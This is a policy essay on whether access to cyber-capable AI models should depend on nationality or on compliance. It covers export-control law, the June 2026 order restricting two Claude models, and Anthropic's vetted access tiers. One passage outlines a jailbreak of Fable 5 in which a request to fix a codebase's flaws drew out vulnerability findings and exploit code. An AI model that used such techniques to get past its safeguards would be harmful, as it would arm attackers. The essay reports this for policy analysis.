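# Should access to powerful AI models depend on compliance with requirements or on nationality?

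## What an eligibility rule decides, and what "nationality" and "compliance" mean

Some AI models can find and exploit software flaws well enough to give an attacker serious help, and others have abilities in biology that raise a similar worry. Developers and governments limit who may use these dangerous-capability models. An eligibility rule determines who gets access, and it is separate from the safeguards that determine what the model will do for its users. The dispute is over whether eligibility should depend on the applicant's country or on whether the applicant meets requirements on identity, security, purpose and conduct, which an applicant from any country could in principle meet.

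Suppose two honest security firms, one American and one foreign, ask for a model that finds exploitable software flaws. The American firm's staff share logins and nobody reads its logs, so an intruder could use its account for weeks before anyone noticed. The foreign firm secures its accounts well and would notice an intruder within an hour. A rule based on country would give the model to the American firm, while a rule based on security practice would give it to the foreign one. Defenders of the country rule will point out that the foreign firm's government might order it to hand over its access, and defenders of the security rule will answer that a thief with a stolen American login does just as much damage.

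Withdrawing a model from everybody would also take it away from defenders, who want the same output as attackers. A working exploit that lets an attacker break in also lets a defender prove that a flaw is real and get it fixed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for a scheme that gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public, notes that its cyber models can help both groups. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving most users a model that blocks requests for things like proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates a flaw), while letting authenticated researchers make those requests. This requires filters good enough to recognise dangerous requests and resist attempts to trick them. It also requires a system, including eligibility rules, to identify trusted researchers and monitor what they do.

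### Hosted access and published weights

How much an eligibility rule can achieve depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users send it requests over the internet, often through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). *Structured access* (2022) was an early statement of this idea and distinguished sharing information with people from letting them use a tool.

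According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), after release a model's host can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a user's access, or shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), the developer can do none of this to that copy. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass on the modified model without the developer knowing. So if the careless American firm has hosted access and its account shows unusual activity, the provider can suspend it that night, but if the firm had the weights on its own machines, a thief who copied them would keep the model permanently.

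*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access, from models no outsider can use, through API access and API access with fine-tuning (further training for the user's own needs), to downloadable weights and full publication of weights, data and code. An eligibility rule gives almost no control over who uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. A developer can restrict who downloads the weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests doing so for some frontier models, with downloads only for credentialed researchers. But this checks people only once, and afterwards the developer has to rely mostly on the licence. *Beyond the Binary* is sceptical of licences, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's terms prohibited. Developers can also watermark weights to recognise modified copies later, though *Frontier Open-Weight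 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

### Four country tests

People who say that access should depend on "nationality" may mean any of four tests: a person's citizenship, the user's location, the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent, or control by a foreign state. These tests often give the same result, which is why people still confuse them, but they can give different results for an ordinary employee of an international business.

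Suppose a Chinese citizen with a US green card (lawful permanent residence) works in Munich for a German firm owned by a company in Singapore. She asks for access to a powerful AI model.

| Test | What it turns on | Answer in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Her passport | China |
| Location | Where she is when she uses the model | Germany at her desk, the United States on a trip to Boston |
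| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Where the firm, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its head office | Germany by headquarters, Singapore by parent |
| Control by a foreign state | Whether a government owns or directs the firm | Unknown until someone traces who stands behind the Singapore company |

A rule that bars "Chinese users" therefore excludes her under a citizenship test but admits her under a location or headquarters test. Under a control test, it could admit or exclude her, and the result could change next year if the Singapore parent sells a stake.

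All four tests already appear in US regulations, sometimes within one agency's rules. A Justice Department definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.256*, uses location, so a citizen of a "country of concern" who is in the United States counts as a US person. The chip rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, use headquarters. They reach technology from any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a listed group of countries. A Commerce definition of persons under the control or direction of a foreign adversary, also reproduced by CustomsMobile, tests for control by a state. It covers agents, representatives and employees "wherever located", so moving to a friendlier country does not take them outside it.

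Some definitions combine the tests. CustomsMobile's *§ 231.103*, from a Commerce rule on semiconductor subsidies, defines a "foreign entity" by personal status, by the law under which a company exists or its main place of business, and by ownership or control. The German firm is plainly a foreign entity under this definition. The analyst is not one in her own right because she has a green card, but she might count as one through her employer, since the definition also covers persons under a foreign entity's "direction."

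### Five kinds of requirement

"Compliance" is just as loose a word. It can mean obeying the law, following the provider's terms, or having a certificate. Here, a compliance test is an eligibility test whose requirements do not refer to the applicant's country. Those requirements come in five kinds.

The simplest requirement is proof of identity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could adopt know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those banks must carry out to counter money laundering and terrorist financing, starting with proof such as a government-issued ID. Such checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name and give investigators a starting point, though they don't reveal what a user intends.

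Purpose is what the applicant intends to do with the model. OpenAI's form asks for a professional use case. Export law's end-use controls, which are much older, also depend on purpose. *EAR Part 744*, a BIS slide deck by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, describes them as "catch-all" controls because they require a licence based on what the buyer will do with an item, even when the item and the destination would not otherwise need one. The control on chemical and biological weapons uses applies worldwide.

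Security practice is the requirement that separates the two firms at the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes requires a technology control plan from a company that wants to share controlled technology with foreign staff. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* list what officials look for: management commitment, a physical security plan, an information security plan, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation. A provider of a dangerous-capability model could ask for much the same measures.

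"Record" means past conduct. For example, a bank may review a customer's earlier transactions. The US government keeps an Entity List of persons who face extra licence requirements. According to Tongele and colleagues, a listing requires "specific and articulable facts" about involvement in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or a significant risk of it. The published list is sorted by country, but an entity is listed for what it has done or may do.

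Continuing duties begin after admission. The user must keep logs, accept monitoring, report incidents such as a stolen login, and answer the provider's questions. Tongele and colleagues describe a counterpart in export control, the Unverified List. Before shipping to a party on that list, an exporter must get a statement from the party confirming the end use and agreeing to cooperate with a check.

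That list also shows that the division between country and compliance is imperfect, because a requirement that doesn't mention country can still be much harder to meet in some countries than in others. BIS adds a party when officials cannot complete a check, which can happen because the host government will not cooperate. A company with a clean compliance record can therefore fail this requirement because of where it is.

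### Individuals and organisations

Some of these tests fit people, such as citizenship, which a passport can prove. Others fit companies and look at things such as their headquarters, owners or security department. OpenAI runs separate tracks for people and companies. In April 2026 it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

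A rule on organisations lets each organisation decide which staff use the model. The provider has only one customer to vet and hold responsible, but people it has never vetted can use the model. A rule on individuals also covers who uses the model within the organisation, and enforcing it is harder than checking logins. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, points out that employees may use a model indirectly, through internal tools, autonomous agents or any system that forwards prompts to it. A firm that must keep foreign nationals from using a model has to know the nationality of everyone who uses any of those tools, including contractors.

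### Deemed exports, foreign persons and the is-informed letter

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, are US rules that already reach individuals by nationality. Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from them.

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the country. *§ 734.13 Export*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, adds the "deemed export", which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Technology here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. So if a company would need a licence to send a controlled chip design to some country, it also needs one to show the design to a recent arrival from that country in its Texas office. BIS reasons in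 its FAQs that working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to pass on sensitive know-how.

Whether using a hosted model counts as a deemed export depends on the meaning of "release". Under the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count for deemed exports. Someone who sends prompts to a hosted model sees its answers but not its weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The most likely counter-argument is that users can distill the model by training a second model on its answers, which copies some of its abilities. Handing over the weights would be a much clearer case of release.

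The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of a foreign person covers any natural person who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. "Foreign national" means the same thing in the EAR. The analyst in Munich is not a foreign person, even though she holds a Chinese passport. Her employer is one, unless it is incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. A company incorporated in Delaware is not a foreign person under this definition even if its owners are in Beijing, which helps explain why other rules depend on the ultimate parent company.

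The EAR treats a release to a foreign person as an export to a single country. BIS guidance from before 2013 gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the UK. Releases to him count as releases to the UK, even when he is visiting Germany or the United States. If he later takes British citizenship while keeping his Indian citizenship, the newer citizenship governs. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for military items, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so a release to this man would count as an export to both India and the UK.

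The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by general rule, but it can also tell one company "individually by specific notice", in what is called an is-informed letter, that certain exports now need a licence. One provision lets BIS do this when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of listed countries. Officials review licence applications under that provision with a presumption that they will deny them. An is-informed letter can be confidential and needs no public rulemaking. It takes effect at once, so the company may not proceed even with a shipment already in transit until it has a licence. The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models took the form of an is-informed letter.

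### Two errors

Every eligibility rule admits some people who go on to misuse the model (wrongful admission) and refuses some who would have used it well (wrongful refusal). Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Because misusers are presumably rare among applicants, a rule can refuse far more legitimate applicants than misusers. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them intend harm. A check that catches nine in ten misusers and mistakenly refuses one in twenty legitimate applicants would stop nine misusers, admit one, and refuse about 500 legitimate applicants. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the same whenever misusers are rare. Whether the check is justified depends on how much harm the one admitted misuser could do and how much good the 500 would have done with the model.

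Providers do not claim to avoid wrongful admission. OpenAI concedes in its form that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and relies on its other safeguards to limit the harm. When a model is hosted, the provider can partly correct the mistake by closing the account, but the user may keep any exploit the model has already written. Once a user has downloaded the weights, the provider cannot undo the mistake. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) weighs a similar asymmetry for governments deciding which models to control. Hoefer 's case for acting early is that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, and the case against is that controls on abilities available elsewhere burden US firms and their allies while doing little to stop a determined adversary.

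Wrongful refusal is easier to overlook because nothing dramatic happens when a defender goes without the tool and some flaws stay unpatched. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic switched the two models off for all customers, so Americans lost access too, although the order did not target them.

An applicant can be honest and still be wrongly admitted. The careless American firm means no harm, but if a thief uses its login, the provider has given an attacker access to the model. A headquarters test applied to the two firms could make both errors.

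## The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was already deciding who could use its strongest cybersecurity model before the US government intervened. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to several large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the scheme. An expansion added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic planned to include overseas organisations in later rounds too, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A foreign electricity company could therefore join if Anthropic considered its systems important enough.

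On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both run on the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode. So members of the public who got around Fable's safeguards could, at worst, gain access to something close to Mythos.

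At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Constantin (2026) reported a week later, in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, had kept the older Mythos Preview.

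Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models in a third letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, mentions a 90-minute limit, which does not appear in Anthropic's statements.

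Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter combined two of the country tests. The territorial test covered sending the model out of the country, and the citizenship test covered releasing it to a foreign national. That wording may also have barred an American visiting Paris from using Fable 5, although Anthropic described the order as one about foreign nationals.

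This explains the first night better than the two weeks that followed. Fable 5 had many public users, but Mythos 5 had only a few customers, all organisations chosen by Anthropic. Given several days, some of them could presumably have certified which of their staff were US citizens or permanent residents. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but he offers no evidence for this.

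Under the order, Anthropic could not let even its own foreign staff use the two models without a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought that a lasting control would also make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad. The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5, but the restriction on Fable 5 applied to them until 30 June.

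### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter, so the government's case comes from what officials and their allies said afterwards. Rozenshtein reports the fullest account, from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

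Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asks the model to fix any flaws in a particular codebase. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws. Before release, outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards with Anthropic's teams, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new model.

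Anthropic's account of 30 June adds a detail missing from the first statement: Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. That code comes closest to what Sacks described. Anthropic answers that weaker models could produce the same results, but this claim rests on tests it ran itself. Its view has some outside support. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings said the Amazon team had asked what any defender would ask.

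The two sides also differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that the company failed to respond seriously to the warning. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) when officials had first raised their concern and whether they had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond.

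Even if Sacks is right about how serious the jailbreak was, that does not explain why the order applied only to foreign nationals. A criminal in Ohio could use the same prompts as one in Minsk. If the government had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, as Sacks says, it wanted to keep the vulnerable model from everyone. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* interprets the order as a safety intervention made with the wrong legal tool, which covered foreign nationals because export control was the only tool immediately available.

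Some evidence points to a concern about country. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says US officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. That would be a reason to vet partners or exclude one, but it is a weak reason to bar a Canadian programmer from Fable 5, and the IAPP reading fits the public evidence better.

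The order may also have been meant to punish Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a "supply chain risk" label that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put on it in March. Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, Rozenshtein notes. The quick reversal is some evidence that punishment was not the motive.

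### The legal basis and the objections to it

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is the military-intelligence rule that lets BIS send an "is informed" letter.

The military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the order also covered Danes and Canadians. Harvard Law Review finds this odd and adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities support a finding of risk, but says the firm knows of no precedent for turning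 such a finding into a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. Commerce could rightly answer that a Russian intelligence service would open its account through a third country, but the same service could also use an American front company, which the order would not have covered.

Harvard Law Review raises a more basic objection that using a hosted model may not be an export at all. BIS's past positions support this. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology itself. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the agency's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power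 over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

The likely objection is that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but this takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a better argument for limiting the volume of use than for treating one foreign user's prompt as an export. Harvard Law Review answers the objection with a comparison to object code, from which engineers can reconstruct source code with effort. The deemed-export rule leaves object code out, so the mere possibility of extraction has not counted as a release before. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have in fact extracted abilities from its models.

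Commerce also has to identify the controlled technology. Legally, technology must be necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick's letter did not identify one. Rozenshtein offers a way around this. If an answer from the model helps someone build attack tools that the export rules already cover, the answer itself might count as technology, and Anthropic plainly does release the model's answers to users. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter controls the models by name and does not mention particular outputs, and that a ban on future answers is again a ban on potential access.

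Rozenshtein, the most sympathetic of these lawyers to the government, called its authority plausible. But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis. He also thought the validity of a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were really inadequate.

He and Harvard Law Review agree that the weights are the clearest case, and some Anthropic employees work with them. The government's legal position was therefore probably strongest against Anthropic's foreign researchers, whom Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5 two weeks later. It was probably weakest against the ordinary users who lost access to Fable 5.

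The four members of Congress raised a procedural objection, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read the 2018 act as requiring before the government identifies an emerging technology. Another objection is that the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, an exemption that Harvard Law Review thinks Anthropic could plausibly use.

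On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

### What the head of BIS told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Kessler said that BIS does not necessarily go through the same process for an is-informed letter, so Commerce could impose the licence requirement alone.

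Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, makes such assessments.

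That answer is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic published on the day the controls ended. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. But the only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability. Kessler did not tell the committee what the evaluation had found.

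Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models and pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. The scheme is less voluntary now that BIS, the agency behind it, has shown what it can do to a company. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

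### The letter of 26 June

In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He did not say whether these safeguards were at Anthropic, at the partners or both. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the entities named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign national employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

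The exemption changed who needed a licence for Mythos 5:

| User | Licence needed from 12 June | Licence needed from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in the United States | No | No |
| Foreign national employed by a listed organisation | Yes | No |
| Foreign national employed by an unlisted US company | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign national employed by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Unlisted foreign company | Yes | Yes |

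An individual's access now depended on whether their employer was approved, rather than on their citizenship. A Chinese engineer on a work visa at a listed electricity company could use Mythos 5, while a British engineer at an unlisted one could not. The exemption for foreign employees does not exclude citizens of China or Russia, even though Lutnick had based the original order on a rule about those countries' military intelligence. An American at an unlisted company needed no licence but still had no access, because Anthropic restored the model only to the approved organisations. The exemption mentions employees but not contractors, so a listed company may still have had to keep foreign contractors away from the model.

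Anthropic could also apply the new test, because it knew which organisation held an account, though not the nationality of each person behind a prompt. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of listed organisations, so Anthropic only had to check whether the organisation was on the list.

Access still depended on country, but the test seems to have moved from the person's nationality to the employer's. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the approved group as "US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". A German electricity company doing the same work with better security would apparently have been ineligible.

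Approval was also not a compliance test, because there were no published requirements for organisations to meet. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access, many of them Fortune 500 firms, but that the administration had not publicly explained how it was choosing them. Government agencies were on the list too, according to Semafor. The government may well have looked at each organisation's security and record, but without published criteria, a refused company cannot tell whether it should improve its security, change its owners or lobby the administration. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios, so an approved company could lose the model without having done anything wrong.

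OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, came under a similar arrangement that day without an export order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, after sharing their names with officials.

### The end of the controls, and foreign access to Mythos 5

Lutnick wrote on 30 June that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and was withdrawing the controls, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a filter that blocks the technique Amazon had reported. It had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic published its own list of commitments, which included giving the government earlier access to new models for testing.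 It is unclear whether these match what the government demanded, and Mint complained in *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* that the terms were "largely a mystery".

Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions no new nationality check. A change to the model ended the restriction on foreign users, which is further reason to think their nationality was never the main problem.

From 30 June no export control barred Anthropic's foreign partners from using Mythos 5, but they did not regain access to it when they regained access to Fable 5. Anthropic said that day that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other domestic and international partners. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described an expansion of Glasswing "in collaboration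 with our partners in the U.S. Government", with priority for defenders of critically important infrastructure who met strict security requirements. Those criteria do not refer to country, but the US government was still involved in the expansion.

The European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). No export order was in force by then, but ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the version Anthropic had released on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5, did not get the new version either, and Anthropic had not explained why.

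The position of foreign companies is less clear. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme for vetted security professionals with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. It said that existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. In its notice, Anthropic did not mention nationality or say whether those members include the overseas companies that joined before June.

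## The case for judging applicants by compliance

Advocates of judging applicants by compliance argue that an attacker gets help from a restricted model either by passing the checks and then misusing it, or by stealing the access of someone who passed them honestly. The first depends on what users do and the second on how well they guard their accounts, and knowing a user's nationality doesn't settle either question. Advocates conclude that a provider should check conduct and security directly, and should consider nationality only if it adds something those checks miss.

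Armin Ronacher, a European programmer, criticized the passport test in *Dangerous Technology For Americans Only* (2026) the day after the June order. He argues that a model too dangerous for everyone must be too dangerous for Americans too, so a rule that exempts Americans can't really be about safety. He sums up the order this way: "If you have the wrong passport, you are not to be trusted."

The government could answer that the models are dangerous only in the hands of a hostile state. Ronacher himself contrasts the order with a refusal to sell to hostile governments, and he is astonished that nationality itself has become the boundary. His objection is therefore strong against a citizenship test that covers Danes and Canadians, but much weaker against a test of whether a foreign state controls the applicant. His argument is also awkward for supporters of vetting to rely on, because he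 wants broad access and open-source software, and trusts neither companies nor governments to decide who may use what.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes vetting applicants for the most capable models. Access would require a legitimate need, a responsible organisation, technical safeguards, and records that trace every use to an accountable person. Anyone, even anonymous users, could use deliberately limited models for learning. Public bodies, rather than developers, would set the tiers.

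Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving them different levels of access. She complains in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that developers now set those levels ad hoc and that the US government has begun to decide the matter in private. She wants shared, published criteria based on old rules of information security, such as least privilege (each user gets only the access the task needs) and time limits. She also reports that US and foreign technology and security executives signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the June controls and to assess AI risks openly in future.

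The argument is strong in practice largely because foreign defenders maintain software that Americans use. Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs. The OpenBSD project is run from Canada. When its developers fix a flaw, American companies that run OpenBSD become safer, so a nationality rule that denied those developers the model would leave the companies exposed for longer.

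CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the real effect was at least five times larger, since only some partners answered its survey. This is good evidence that vetted organisations used the model defensively. However, the figure comes from Anthropic itself, and it combines all partners, so it doesn't show how much the foreign ones contributed.

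Hurel adds that countries that can lose access overnight will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. This concern is partly about American influence. A hospital in Chile does no harm by switching to Alibaba's Qwen, but the American provider can no longer monitor the hospital's use, and the hospital may have to defend itself with a weaker tool.

Finally, a compliance test gives applicants a reason to improve their security. An applicant can do little about its nationality, but it can buy security keys for its staff. If it does, everyone whose data it holds benefits, even if it never gets the model. No source here measures whether refused applicants do improve, so this remains an argument about what a rule should encourage. The incentive also works only if applicants know what the rule requires.

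### The criteria in *Asymmetry by Design*

*Asymmetry by Design*, published in June 2025, set out such requirements for cyber models before any developer had a programme on the scale of Glasswing. It advises developers to promote weak models widely, manage access to more capable ones, and restrict the most capable to a few selected defenders.

An organisation that wants advanced abilities should first meet four baseline criteria:

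- moderately mature security and no history of malicious behaviour
- no major regulatory violations, and a record of following existing security standards
- a working system for overseeing how its staff use the model and for responding to threats
- a track record of resolving security incidents.

None of these refers to country. Together they cover both routes to harm, since an organisation's record helps predict whether it will misuse the model, and its security helps predict whether a thief could steal and misuse it.

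Developers then rank the organisations that pass. One scale is criticality, which is how much damage a breach of the organisation would cause. It depends on market share, the number of users in different countries, how far governments and essential industries rely on the organisation, and how many other companies use its products. *Asymmetry by Design* uses the SolarWinds attack to show why suppliers matter. Attackers hid malicious code in a routine update from one software company and breached about 18,000 organisations.

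The other scale, maturity, covers staff with AI expertise, outside audits, security certificates, internal rules on AI, legal duties, and a habit of sharing threat information. Large operating-system makers and cloud companies come first because they score high on both scales. Critical organisations that score low on maturity, such as many energy and water companies, share first place with them. Skilled security researchers whose own systems matter less come next, because their work protects other people.

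Placing weakly defended utilities near the front of the queue for access is hard to reconcile with the baseline requirement for moderately mature security. A water company with two IT staff may badly need help finding its flaws and still fail that requirement. *Asymmetry by Design* describes one solution, in which a tightly controlled operator, perhaps a government, runs the model against the utility's systems and hands over the results. The utility would then benefit without holding an account that someone could steal.

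A leading proposal for judging defenders by their practices still includes country among its ranking factors. Under the proposal, developers should consider an organisation's location, ownership and suppliers, and its ties to "adversarial countries", because these may raise the risk of misuse or unwanted access. Country can therefore count against some defenders, but only as one factor among many and for a stated reason, which is very different from barring every foreign national.

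### Glasswing and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic chose the first organisations in Project Glasswing itself. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the organisations Anthropic added in June came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams. Anyone with a paid account can now apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that differ in how much attack work the model will do.

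| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
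| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security the applicant must attest to | Multi-factor login; software keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, keys replaced every seven days, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | All the Red Team controls, single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection |
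| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

Individuals prove who they are with a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

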